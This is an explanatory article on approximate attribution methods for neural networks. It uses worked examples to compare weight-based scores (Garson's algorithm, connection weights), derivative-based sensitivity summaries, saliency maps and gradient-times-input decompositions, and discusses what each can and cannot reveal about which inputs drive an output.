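# Approximate explanations of neural networks: which inputs drive the output, and what such explanations can and cannot say

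## What does it mean for an input to drive a neural network's output?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable coefficients. It takes a list of numbers, which may encode the fields of a loan application, the pixels of a photograph or the words of a sentence, and computes one or more output numbers, such as a risk of default or a score for each animal the photograph might show. A training procedure adjusts the coefficients over many examples until the outputs are close to the right ones. Training does not assign a purpose to any single coefficient, and a trained network does not come with an explanation of which inputs produced a particular output. Anyone who wants an explanation has to construct one, and it is usually approximate. The most common kind is an attribution, which assigns each input a number for its part in one output.

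People want these explanations for different reasons. In one case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment had found her credit standing insufficient. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2025 that she was entitled to an explanation that would let her understand and challenge the decision, according to its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024), a survey of explanation methods for language models, groups physicians with such customers, since both have to deal with a particular case. Developers investigating an odd failure may also want an explanation of a single output. Business managers and scientists mostly want to know how a model behaves in general.

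### A network small enough to work by hand

A neural network consists of units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. A common activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which returns z if z is positive and zero otherwise. Units between the inputs and the output are called hidden units. They usually form layers, and the results of one layer are the inputs to the next. The output is often a plain weighted sum of the last hidden layer's results. A classifier has one such sum, called a score, for each class, and an explanation normally concerns one score at a time.

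The example network has two inputs, x1 and x2, and two hidden units:

f(x1, x2) = 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) − ReLU(x1 − x2)

The first hidden unit has weights 1 and 1 and a bias of −1. The second has weights 1 and −1 and no bias. The output is the sum of the two units' results, weighted by 2 and −1. These numbers were chosen for convenience, not learned from training data. A forward pass computes the output from the inputs, layer by layer, and takes only a few lines for this network.

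| Step | x1 = 2, x2 = 1 | x1 = 0, x2 = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum in the first hidden unit, x1 + x2 − 1 | 2 + 1 − 1 = 2 | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 |
| First hidden unit after ReLU | 2 | 0 |
| Sum in the second hidden unit, x1 − x2 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Second hidden unit after ReLU | 1 | 0 |
| Output | 2·2 − 1 = 3 | 2·0 − 0 = 0 |

So f(2, 1) = 3 and f(0, 0) = 0. The activation function changes a value only in the right-hand column, where it turns −1 into 0. Without it, the network would reduce to 2(x1 + x2 − 1) − (x1 − x2), which is x1 + 3x2 − 2. That formula also gives 3 at (2, 1), but it gives −2 at (0, 0). The textbook chapter *Multilayer Perceptrons* in Dive into Deep Learning shows that, in a network of any size, hidden layers without activation functions collapse into a single linear formula.

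### Why a linear model needs no approximation

A linear model's output is the sum f(x) = b + β1x1 + … + βnxn. Each term after the intercept b contains only one input, so the coefficient times the input is exactly what that input adds to the output.

The intercept doesn't belong to any input, and it cancels out when the output is compared with a baseline, which is a reference input or a set of reference inputs. If the baseline is x′, then f(x) − f(x′) is the sum of the terms βi(xi − x′i). If the baseline is the population average μi, the share of input i is βi(xi − μi), which is the formula *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) uses for linear models. The choice of baseline changes the shares even in a linear model. For an applicant with an average income, the share of income is zero if the baseline is the average, but may be very large if the baseline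 is an income of zero. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the usual baselines: all zeros, the population average, samples from the training data, or something suited to the type of data, such as a blurred copy of a photograph.

Exact shares can still be hard to understand. Rousseeuw (2024), in *Explainable Linear and Generalized Linear Models by the Predictions Plot*, asks whether it is easy to see which terms of a regression have the largest effect, and proposes a plot to help. A coefficient per year of age can't be compared directly with a coefficient per dollar of income, and inputs that rise and fall together make the coefficients themselves harder to interpret. These problems make the formula harder to read, but the division of the output is still exact once the baseline is fixed.

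With hidden units, a single number may no longer describe an input's effect, because that effect can depend on the other inputs. In the example network, raising x1 from 0 to 1 lowers the output from 0 to −1 when x2 is 0, but raises it from 0 to 2 when x2 is 1. In the first case, the sum x1 + x2 − 1 only reaches zero, so the first hidden unit stays off, and the second subtracts 1. In the second case, the first hidden unit comes on and the second stays off.

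Statisticians call this an interaction. Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*, say that a group of inputs interacts if the function cannot be written as a sum of functions that each leave out at least one input in the group. If two inputs don't interact, then f(x1, x2) = g(x1) + h(x2), and changing x1 from 0 to 1 changes the output by g(1) − g(0) whatever the value of x2. In the example network, this change is −1 for one value of x2 and 2 for the other, so no such g and h exist. Tsang and colleagues also prove that inputs can interact only if they feed, directly or through other units, into a common hidden unit. If one hidden unit in the example network took only x1 and the other only x2, the output would be a function of x1 plus a function of x2, and each input would have an exact share again.

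Size is the more familiar obstacle, but it does not fully explain why attributions are approximate. A single prediction can involve millions of multiplications, and the chapter *Methods Overview* in the textbook Interpretable Machine Learning says a person has no chance of following them all. Yet even when we can see every step, as with f(2, 1) = 3 above, the arithmetic does not determine how much of the 3 belongs to x1, because it does not determine which input the threshold of 1 in the first hidden unit should count against.

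In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) considered whether the attributions of any group of inputs add up to the change in output when that group is set to zero. They proved that five attribution methods all meet this condition for every group if and only if the model is linear, or behaves linearly on the task at hand, in which case all five give identical attributions. Their intuition is that one number per input leaves too few degrees of freedom to capture the inputs' joint effects.

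### Four questions behind "which inputs matter?"

Since there is no exact way to divide a network's output among its inputs, anyone explaining the output has to decide what each input's score should mean. The question "which inputs matter?" has at least four meanings, and a method that works well for one can mislead a reader who has another in mind.

The question may be how the output responds to a small change in an input. This is the sensitivity, the partial derivative of the output with respect to that input. Or the question may be how the output's current value divides among the inputs. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with a linear model of an investor's capital in ten years, C = 1.05x1 + 10x2, where x1 and x2 are the sums put into two investments. An extra dollar in the second investment returns almost ten times as much as an extra dollar in the first. But if the investor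 puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final $115,000 and the second for $10,000 (the paper misprints this last figure as $1,000). The two measures rank the investments in opposite orders, and both are correct. An investor would use the coefficients to decide where to put the next dollar and the shares to account for the total. Ideally, the shares add up to the output minus the output at the baseline.

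In a third sense, an input drives the output to the extent that the output would change without it. In a linear model, this change equals the input's share of the output. With hidden units, the two can differ. For example, suppose a network takes readings x1 and x2 from two smoke detectors, each 0 or 1, and computes ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2 − x1), which equals the larger reading. When both readings are 1, the output is 1, and it stays 1 if either reading alone is set to 0, so a removal test gives neither detector any credit. But the output falls to 0 if both are set to 0, so a division of the output has to credit at least one of them. Removal also has to be defined, because most networks cannot run with an input missing. Some value has to replace it, and the replacement may produce an off-distribution input, one unlike anything in the training data.

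The fourth meaning is about the world, which the model is used to study. A medical researcher who asks whether a biomarker matters usually wants to know about the disease. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) uses small counterexamples to show that an input can appear important to a model when it is unrelated to the target, or unimportant when it is related. Let the target Y and the input X1 be unrelated random noise, let X2 be an exact copy of X1, and let the model be x1 − x2. On real data the two inputs cancel, so the model always outputs 0. Shuffling only X1's values stops them from cancelling and raises the expected squared error from 1 to 3, so X1 appears important although it carries no information about Y. For the opposite error, suppose that X2 determines the average of Y, while X1 determines only how widely Y scatters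 around that average. The model with the smallest squared error predicts the average, so it does not depend on X1, although X1 and Y are associated.

Chen and colleagues call the two aims being "true to the model" and "true to the data", and they show the difference using health survey records from 25,535 people. They fitted a linear model that predicts five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. An attribution method that breaks the correlations between inputs assigned no credit to body mass index, while one that preserves them assigned it some, because the index carries information about the inputs that the model uses.

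Chen and colleagues argue that which version to prefer depends on the purpose. For a refused loan applicant, who wants to understand the bank's model, they simulated applicants setting their features to the average one at a time, in order of attribution. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the version that is true to the model. For a linear model, this nearly follows from the definitions, since changing an input that the model does not use cannot change the prediction. For a cancer biologist, who wants to learn about genes, they simulated a drug response from 40 of 1,000 genes, using real expression data from leukaemia patients. The version that is true to the data recovered more of the 40. That test used a lasso regression, which tends to pick a few inputs from a correlated group and drop the rest. Using an elastic net, a regression that spreads weight across correlated inputs,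 gave some of the same benefit without changing the attribution method.

*ExplainerPFN* (2026) still describes the tension between being true to the model and being true to the data as well known. Its method estimates attributions from the data and the predictions alone, without access to the model, so they can only be true to the data. Meeting either aim does not make an attribution causal. Sarpong and Commey point out that most attributions measure association relative to a chosen reference, and become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, which authors rarely state.

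### One output or a whole population

Each of these questions can concern a single case or many. A local explanation accounts for one output, and a global explanation describes the model's behaviour over a whole population of inputs. (Ancona and colleagues use the same two words differently, "local" for sensitivity and "global" for shares against a baseline.)

An input can matter little for a single prediction (locally) but dominate across the population (globally). *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) gives the example of a linear model in which one normally distributed input has a large coefficient. That input moves the predictions a great deal across the population, but contributes almost nothing in a case where its value is near zero. An average effect can also differ from the effect in each individual setting. In the example network,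 raising x1 from 0 to 1 changed the output by −1 in one setting and by 2 in the other, so the mean change of 0.5 describes neither.

Global measures don't always agree with one another either, because an input can "drive" the output in more than one sense. Ewald and colleagues trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict daily bicycle rentals from 731 days of records. They ranked its inputs by how much the error grew when they shuffled an input's values, and again by how much it grew when they retrained the model without that input. Both rankings put temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the start of the records in the top six, but in a different order. The model predicted well, with a test R² of 0.90, but the two methods measure different things.

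### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation can convince its readers and still be wrong about the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible to the extent that people find it convincing, and faithful to the extent that it reflects the process that produced the output. In their worst case, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive but unfaithful explanation, and believes the explanation shows how the model reached the prediction.

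An explanation can help people do their work without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever a model's answer is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Its users would soon trust the sensible-looking highlights, reject the silly ones and make better decisions, while learning nothing about which words the model had depended on. People can't judge faithfulness by eye either, because anyone who could would already understand the model. Yet Ewald and colleagues cite a study in which practitioners from industry and science chose explanation methods mainly on superficial grounds, such as the year of publication or agreement with what they already believed.

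It is hard to test whether an explanation reflects "the process that really produced the output", and Jacovi and Goldberg concede that the field has no standard definition of faithfulness. A more workable definition is how well an explanation predicts what the network does under stated changes to its input or internals. This makes faithfulness a matter of degree, as they recommend. An approximation discards information, so it will be wrong for some inputs, and a search for one counterexample will nearly always succeed. It is more useful to know for which models, tasks and regions of input an explanation is faithful enough to act on. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis from November 2026, describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because researchers can measure it only through proxies that rest on different assumptions and can give different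 results for different tasks or models.

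## Can an input's importance be read from the weights?

In a linear model, an input's coefficient is enough to work out its effect. A trained network also has coefficients, called weights, which anyone with the model can look up. An obvious way to rank the inputs is therefore to combine the weights along every path from each input to the output, which needs no data and almost no computation. Ecologists, hydrologists and chemists have done this since the 1990s, mostly with networks that have a single hidden layer.

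### Adding up the weights

Let w_ij be the weight from input i to hidden unit j, and v_j the weight from that unit to the output. G. D. Garson proposed the older method in 1991. Garson's algorithm divides each hidden unit's credit among the inputs in proportion to the size of their weights, whatever their signs. It then adds up each input's credit over all the hidden units and turns the totals into percentages. *Understanding the input-output relationship of neural networks in the time series forecasting* (2021), a study of radon levels in an underground laboratory, gives the sum for input i as

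G_i = Σ_j ( |w_ij·v_j| / Σ_k |w_kj·v_j| )

where k runs over all the inputs. The connection-weight method keeps the signs and skips the division:

C_i = Σ_j w_ij·v_j

The table shows both methods applied to the example network, whose hidden units have input weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) and output weights 2 and −1.

| Step | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Product of weights through the first hidden unit | 1·2 = 2 | 1·2 = 2 |
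| Product of weights through the second hidden unit | 1·(−1) = −1 | (−1)·(−1) = 1 |
| Connection weight (sum of the products) | 1 | 3 |
| Garson's share in the first hidden unit | 2/(2 + 2) = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Garson's share in the second hidden unit | 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Garson's score | 50% | 50% |

Garson's algorithm gives the inputs equal importance, while the connection weights make x2 three times as important as x1. Without its activation functions, the example network reduces to x1 + 3x2 − 2, and the connection weights are always the coefficients of this linear formula. As Koenen and Wright (2023) explain in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, the same holds for deeper networks, where the method multiplies the weights along each path through all the layers. They also describe a local version, which multiplies each connection weight by the input's value.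 At (2, 1) it gives 2 and 3, which add up to 5, but the output is 3. The missing −2 comes from the first hidden unit's bias.

### Two versions of Garson's formula

In the formula for G_i above, v_j appears in both the numerator and the denominator of each fraction, so it cancels. A hidden unit with a tiny output weight then counts as much as one that dominates the output. Another version in circulation avoids this by multiplying each unit's shares by the size of its output weight:

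G_i = Σ_j |v_j| · ( |w_ij| / Σ_k |w_kj| )

We can call them the cancelling version and the output-weighted version. They agree on the example network but can disagree badly on real ones. *Construction of a Robust Cofactor Self-Sufficient Bienzyme Biocatalytic System for Dye Decolorization* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2019) applied both to a network with six hidden units that predicts how fast a pair of enzymes removes a dye from water.

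| Input | Cancelling version | Output-weighted version | Connection weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of the two enzymes | 20.94% | 54.99% | 28.01 |
| Concentration of dye | 52.33% | 37.83% | 10.16 |
| Concentration of product | 26.73% | 7.19% | −3.64 |

The enzyme ratio ranks last in the cancelling version of Garson's algorithm and first in the output-weighted version, because the two treat one hidden unit differently. In the weights that Ding and colleagues publish, this unit has an output weight of 12.85, about 90% of the total for all six units, and the enzyme ratio accounts for about 60% of its incoming weight. The cancelling version counts all six units equally, whereas in the output-weighted version this unit almost entirely determines the result.

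Published work uses both versions under Garson's name, so a percentage described only as "Garson's" is ambiguous. *Understanding the Mechanisms Modelled by Artificial Neural Networks for Hydrological Prediction* (Kingston, Maier and Lambert, 2003) gives the version in which the output weight cancels. So does the code of a widely available R function, *R/NeuralNetTools_gar.R*, which multiplies by the output weight and then divides by a sum that contains it. *Prediction of Bonding Strength of Externally Bonded SRP Composites*, an engineering study, leaves out the output weight, which is equivalent. *Prediction of phenolic compounds and glucose content from dilute inorganic acid pretreatment* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2021) uses the output-weighted version.

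### Tests on data with known answers

Researchers can only tell which method ranks inputs correctly if they already know the right ranking. An earlier comparison of eight methods in ecology used a real dataset, where nobody knew the true importance of the inputs. Olden, Joy and Death (2004), in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, repeated it with simulated data whose numerical relationships they had defined. They trained networks on the data and compared each method's ranking of the inputs with the true one.

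The average similarity between the two rankings was 0.92 for connection weights and between 0.28 and 0.74 for the other methods. Only connection weights consistently ranked all the inputs correctly. The other methods identified only the first few important inputs or none. Garson's algorithm, the method ecologists used most, did worst.

Olden and colleagues conclude that their comparison generalises to other data, but that depends on the kind of relationship in the data, because a linear one favours the connection weights method. *Migrating from partial least squares discriminant analysis to artificial neural networks* points out that in a network with linear activation functions, the inputs' contributions can be read from its linear coefficients. The connection weights method computes those coefficients. Garson's algorithm is at a disadvantage here because it ignores signs. If an input raises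 the output of a linear network through one hidden unit and lowers it by the same amount through another, the effects cancel and the input does nothing, but Garson's algorithm adds them, as Kingston and colleagues observe.

With a curved relationship, the cancellation can be the mistake. Take the network

ReLU(x1) + ReLU(−x1) + 0.1·ReLU(x2)

whose first two terms add up to the absolute value of x1. If both inputs range from −1 to 1, x1 can move the output by 1 and x2 can move it by only 0.1. Yet the connection weight of x1 is 1 − 1 = 0, while that of x2 is 0.1, so the method ranks the inputs in the wrong order. Garson's algorithm gets the order right, with 67% for x1 in the cancelling version and 95% in the output-weighted one.

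Relationships that change direction are common in practice. In the dye experiments, the reaction was fastest when the ratio of the two enzymes was 1 to 5, and it slowed when the ratio moved in either direction. A single positive connection weight of 28.01 for the enzyme ratio can't represent this rise and fall.

Other checks of weight-based methods have also used linear data. *Variable importance in neural networks*, a post on the blog R is my friend, tested a variant of Garson's algorithm that keeps the signs. It simulated 10,000 observations of eight inputs, made the response a linear function of the inputs plus noise, and found that the scores closely followed the true coefficients. The post calls the results reliable "with certainty" but suggests trying a more complex response, with quadratic terms and interactions.

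### Comparing the weights with chance

Training leaves some weight on every input, including useless ones, so a small score may mean nothing. In 2002 Olden and Jackson proposed a randomisation test to separate real contributions from chance. Kingston and colleagues describe a variant that works as follows:

1. Train a network on the real data and record each input's connection weight.
2. Shuffle the target values, so that they no longer have any relationship to the inputs.
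3. Train a new network on the shuffled data and record its connection weights.
4. Repeat the shuffling and training many times.
5. Keep an input if its connection weight in the real network is larger than 95% of those it received in the shuffled ones.

They applied a similar rule to the hidden units, removed whatever failed, and repeated the whole procedure until nothing more failed.

The test data came from a linear time series in which each value is the sum of 0.3 times the value one step back, −0.6 times the value four steps back, −0.5 times the value nine steps back, and noise. The network started with the previous 15 values as inputs and five hidden units. The procedure kept exactly the three correct inputs and removed all the hidden units, after four rounds with one training algorithm and after seven with another. With the better algorithm, the remaining weights were 0.31, −0.68 and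 −0.56, close to the true values.

This is a good result for selecting inputs, but it provides little evidence about reading weights through a hidden layer, since the final network didn't have one. Each of its connection weights was a single weight, much like a regression coefficient. The test also relies on the connection weight being a valid measure of importance. In the absolute-value network above, x1 has a connection weight of zero, so it would fail the test no matter how much data there was.

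### Biases and activation functions

Garson's formula and the connection-weight formula both leave out biases and activation functions, which determine which weights matter for a given input. In the example network at (0.5, 0.2), the first hidden unit receives 0.5 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.3 and is off. The second receives 0.3, so the output is −0.3. Raising x1 to 0.6 leaves the first unit off and lowers the output to −0.4. The connection weight of x1 is +1, which has the wrong sign here. It describes the network correctly only where both hidden units are on, as they are at (2, 1). Partial derivatives avoid this particular error because they depend on which units are on.

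If the first unit's bias changes from −1 to −100, that unit stays off for any inputs that add up to less than 100, and the network computes only −ReLU(x1 − x2). Within that range, raising x2 by one can raise the output by at most 1, and raising x1 can never raise it. The connection weights are still 1 and 3, and Garson's scores are still 50% and 50%.

Something similar may have happened in the dye network. Its dominant hidden unit has a bias of 5.02, and Ding and colleagues scaled their data to lie between −1 and 1, so the unit receives 5.02 when all three inputs are in the middle of their ranges. If its activation function is tanh, a common S-shaped curve that levels off at 1, its output is then within 0.0001 of that limit. Raising the enzyme ratio from the middle to the top of its range would change the unit's contribution to the network's output by only about 0.001. The ratio may still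 matter, because the unit responds when the inputs are low, but the 54.99% comes mostly from a unit whose output would barely change over much of the data.

### One function, several sets of scores

Different weights can compute the same function but give different importance scores. Suppose a network has two ReLU hidden units with input weights (3, 1) and (1, 3), and both output weights are 1. By symmetry, the output-weighted version of Garson's algorithm gives 50% to each input. If we then multiply the first unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its output weight by 10, the network's output stays the same for every input, because ReLU(10z) equals 10·ReLU(z).

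| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Weights into the first hidden unit | 3 and 1 | 30 and 10 |
| Output weight of the first hidden unit | 1 | 0.1 |
| Credit of x1 | 0.75 + 0.25 = 1 | 0.075 + 0.25 = 0.325 |
| Credit of x2 | 0.25 + 0.75 = 1 | 0.025 + 0.75 = 0.775 |
| Output-weighted Garson score | 50% and 50% | 30% and 70% |

The connection weights method passes this test because the factors of 10 cancel in each product, so both inputs keep a score of 4. The cancelling version of Garson's algorithm also passes, but only because it doesn't use the output weights. If the second unit's output weight were 0.001 instead of 1, x1 would have nearly three times the effect of x2 when both units are on, but this version would still give each input 50%.

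All these scores also depend on the units in which the inputs are measured. If someone recorded x1 in the example network in centimetres instead of metres, its weights would have to be 100 times smaller to give the same outputs. Its connection weight would fall from 1 to 0.01 and its Garson score from 50% to about 1%. Putting all inputs on a common scale before training, as Ding and colleagues and Luo and colleagues did, removes this effect, but the scores then depend on the scale chosen.

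Connection weights can also differ between networks that compute the same function. For inputs above −10, both of these networks compute x1 + 1.5x2:

- ReLU(x1 + 10) + 1.5·ReLU(x2 + 10) − 25
- ReLU(x1) − ReLU(−x1) + 1.5·ReLU(x2 + 10) − 15

The connection weights in the upper network are 1 and 1.5, which match the true coefficients. In the lower network they are 2 and 1.5, which puts x1 ahead of x2. The output-weighted Garson scores also change order, from 40% and 60% to 57% and 43%. Connection weights can therefore rank the inputs incorrectly even when the function is linear.

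Training usually starts from random weights, and the training data give no reason to prefer one of two networks that fit them equally well. Kingston and colleagues compared two networks from their time-series experiment. One had the three correct inputs and no hidden units. The other came from an early round of pruning and still had all 15 inputs and two hidden units. Their errors on the noisy data were almost identical (0.544 and 0.542), but their connection weights were very different.

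| Input | True coefficient | 3 inputs, no hidden units | 15 inputs, 2 hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step back | 0.3 | 0.315 | 0.871 |
| 4 steps back | −0.6 | −0.680 | −1.344 |
| 9 steps back | −0.5 | −0.555 | −0.987 |
| 12 steps back | 0 | not included | 3.498 |
| 13 steps back | 0 | not included | 3.530 |

The scores probably misdescribe the bigger network. Its two largest scores belong to inputs that have no direct effect in the true process. Kingston and colleagues take this as evidence that the network had learned the wrong relationship, which its prediction error had not revealed. But they also report that the two networks' outputs nearly coincided when plotted. If the output really rose by about 3.5 for each unit of those two inputs, the curves would have been far apart. One possible reason for the misleading scores is that the bigger network's hidden units work mostly where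 their activation function is nearly flat.

A common remedy is to train many networks and average their scores. Averaging reduces the influence of any one starting point, but it can't correct an error that all the scores share, such as leaving out the biases. The CRAN guide to the R package that includes both methods advises against comparing connection weights between different models at all.

### Weight-based scores in current research

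Researchers still use both methods, helped by free software such as the R package that Beck describes in *NeuralNetTools* (2018). RDocumentation (2022), a catalogue of R packages, lists 4,867 monthly downloads for it. In chemistry, *A novel MOF-based electrochemical sensor for simultaneous quantification of nitrophenols* applies Garson's method to a network that estimates the concentrations of two similar pollutants from two electrical signals. The method ranked each pollutant's own signal as the more important input for estimating its concentration, as a chemist would expect.

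Importance scores matter more when they guide policy. Hu, Song and Peng (2026), in *Modeling the relationship between residents’ happiness and human settlement quality*, trained a network on 10,885 questionnaires from Wuhan, China, to predict residents' happiness from their ratings of 54 features of their surroundings, grouped into eight categories. Using what they call the Garson method, they attribute 25.6% of the influence to health and comfort and 17.7% to safety, and they recommend priorities for public spending.

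The published formula matches neither version of Garson's algorithm. It adds up the absolute values of the weights from all the inputs into one hidden unit, then divides by a term built from the squares of those weights. The result is therefore a score for the hidden unit, not for an input. And because the squares are in the denominator, doubling all the weights could not raise the score. The published percentages may come from software that applies a standard version, but readers can't tell from the formula which one. In the dye study, the choice of version moved an input from last place to first.

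Hu and colleagues also write that the top two categories explain "43.267% of the model's variance". Garson's scores are shares of weight, and the calculation doesn't measure how much the predictions vary. The published figures for the ecological category add up exactly to its total of 11.657%, so a category's score is the sum of its features' scores, and categories with more features tend to score higher. Safety has nine of the 54 features. If every feature had the same weight, safety would receive 16.7%, only one percentage point less than the score that ranks it second.

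## What does the network's response to small changes show?

An input's sensitivity is the partial derivative of the output with respect to that input. Unlike weight-based scores, it takes biases and activation functions into account. It describes how the whole network behaves near one particular set of input values.

### The derivative through a hidden layer

Suppose we raise input x_i by a tiny amount h and leave the other inputs alone. The sum in hidden unit j changes by w_ij·h. The unit's result changes by that amount times φ′(z_j), the slope of the activation function at the unit's current sum z_j. The output weight v_j multiplies this change, and the output adds up the changes from all the units. Dividing by h gives the chain rule for one hidden layer:

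∂f/∂x_i = Σ_j w_ij · φ′(z_j) · v_j

The slope of a ReLU is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. At (2, 1) both units of the example network are on, so the derivative for x1 is 1·1·2 + 1·1·(−1) = 1, and the derivative for x2 is 1·1·2 + (−1)·1·(−1) = 3. These derivatives equal the connection weights because every slope is 1.

| Example point | First hidden unit | Second hidden unit | Derivative for x1 | Derivative for x2 |
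|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | on | on | 1 | 3 |
| (1, 2) | on | off | 2 | 2 |
| (0.5, 0.2) | off | on | −1 | 1 |
| (0.2, 0.5) | off | off | 0 | 0 |

For deeper networks, *NeuralSens* (Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz, 2022) expresses the derivative as a product of matrices that alternate between each layer's weights and its activation slopes. Software multiplies these matrices from the output backwards, so one pass gives the derivatives for all the inputs.

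Derivatives also avoid the problem of different weights giving different scores for the same function. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) point out in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that derivatives depend only on the function, not on how a network implements it. The two networks in the previous section that compute x1 + 1.5x2 have different connection weights, but both have a derivative of 1 with respect to x1 and 1.5 with respect to x2.

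### Summaries over a dataset

A derivative describes one point. To describe a population, Pizarroso and colleagues compute it for every row of a dataset and report its mean, standard deviation and root mean square for each input. If the example network's data are spread evenly over the square where both inputs lie between 0 and 1, each of the four on-off combinations covers a quarter of the data.

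| Summary of the derivatives | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Standard deviation | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| Root mean square | 1.22 | 1.87 |

The root mean square of the derivatives is a better measure of importance than their mean, because positive and negative effects can cancel in the mean. In the absolute-value network of the previous section, the derivative with respect to x1 is −1 on one side of zero and 1 on the other. Its mean over symmetric data is 0, but its root mean square is 1, compared with 0.07 for the input that hardly matters.

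If an input's effect is linear and doesn't depend on the other inputs, its derivative is the same in every row and the standard deviation is zero. A larger standard deviation can mean that the relationship is curved or that the inputs interact. For example, the derivative of x1² is 2x1, which varies with x1. The derivative of x1·x2 with respect to x1 is x2, which varies with x2, although the output is a straight line in x1 for any fixed x2. *NeuralSens* describes both as a non-linear relationship. Plotting the derivatives against the input's own values helps to distinguish them. In a network that predicts Madrid's daily electricity demand, the derivative for temperature is negative on cold days, when people use heating, and positive on hot days, when they use air conditioning, a pattern that the mean alone would mostly hide.

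Like weight-based scores, derivatives depend on the units of measurement, so Pizarroso and colleagues advise putting the inputs on a common scale first. If we divide each input by its standard deviation, for example, the derivative gives the change in output per standard deviation of the input.

They tested the summaries on simulated data with three independent, normally distributed inputs and the output X1² − 0.5·X2 plus a little noise. X3 had no effect. A network with ten hidden units gave these results:

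| Input | Mean | Standard deviation | Root mean square |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | −0.005 | 1.945 | 1.945 |
| X2 | −0.486 | 0.067 | 0.490 |
| X3 | −0.003 | 0.030 | 0.030 |

These are close to the true values, which are a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 for X1, a constant −0.5 for X2, and zero for X3. The spread for X2 is small but not zero, even though its true effect is exactly linear. The package had no test for whether a spread is small enough to ignore.

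To see whether the summaries depend on the network, they trained 50 networks with one hidden unit, 50 with ten and 50 with 20, each from different random starting weights. When the networks had enough hidden units to predict well, the summaries varied negligibly relative to their own size. One hidden unit isn't enough here because its output can only rise or only fall as X1 grows, so it can't follow a parabola.

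This is an advantage over connection weights, which can differ widely between networks with nearly the same error. But *NeuralSens* goes too far in asserting that sufficiently accurate networks will have the same derivatives regardless of their training. The inputs in the test were independent, and the claim can fail when they are not. If x1 and x2 are always equal in the data, x1 + x2 and 2x1 make identical predictions, but the derivatives with respect to x1 and x2 are 1 and 1 for the first function and 2 and 0 for the second.

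An average can also hide an input that matters a great deal in a few cases. In *Metric Tools for Sensitivity Analysis with Applications to Neural Networks*, Pizarroso, Alfaya and colleagues (2023) propose a curve for each input instead of a single number. They raise the absolute derivatives to a power α, average them and take the α-th root. At α = 1 this is the ordinary mean, and as α grows it approaches the largest absolute derivative in the dataset. Suppose one input has a derivative of 0.5 in every row, while another has a derivative of 4 in 1% of rows and 0 in the rest. The second input's mean is only 0.04, but its curve rises towards 4 as α grows, while the first input's curve stays at 0.5.

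| α | Steady input | Occasional input |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.86 |
| No limit (maximum) | 0.5 | 4 |

The ranking changes between α = 2 and α = 3. Someone looking for the usual drivers of a model's output would prefer the left end of the curve, and someone checking for rare but drastic effects would prefer the right.

### From sensitivities to shares

People usually display the derivatives for a photograph as a picture. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced the image-specific saliency map, which shows how sensitive the score for one class is to each pixel. Its maps helped outline objects without a model trained for that purpose. The way the derivatives are drawn also affects the picture. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found that taking absolute values gave clearer maps for ordinary photographs, since a dark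 ball on a bright background and a bright ball on a dark one produce derivatives of opposite sign. They also capped the largest values, because a few extreme pixels can leave the rest of the map almost black.

A saliency map shows how sensitive the output is to each input, not how the output divides among the inputs. Gradient times input is a simple attempt to estimate that division. It takes the gradient, which lists the output's partial derivative for each input, and multiplies each derivative by the input's value, just as a linear model's shares are coefficients times inputs. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes the product as a first-order estimate of how much the output would change if the input were set to zero. The method therefore has a baseline of zero, whether or not its user chose one. Smilkov and colleagues observe that if zero encodes black, the method assigns a black ball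 on a white background no share of the output, even when the network recognises the ball correctly. Multiplying by the image can also make a map look sharper merely because the photograph has sharp edges.

At (2, 1), gradient times input gives 2 for x1 and 3 for x2, the same as the local version of the connection weights, and their sum again differs from the output because of the first hidden unit's bias. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, account for the difference by giving the biases a share of their own. If a ReLU network has no biases, multiplying all its inputs by a positive number k multiplies the output by k, and it follows that the gradient-times-input terms add up exactly to the output. A bias works like a weight on an extra input that always equals 1. Treating every bias this way gives the full-gradient decomposition:

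f(x) = Σ_i x_i · ∂f/∂x_i + Σ_j b_j · ∂f/∂b_j

In the example network, only the first hidden unit has a bias, −1. Raising that bias by a small amount raises the output by twice as much, so the bias's share is −1·2 = −2. The full decomposition is 2 + 3 − 2 = 3, which equals the output. At (0.5, 0.2) the first unit is off, so its bias has no effect. The decomposition there is −0.5 + 0.2 + 0 = −0.3, which also equals the output.

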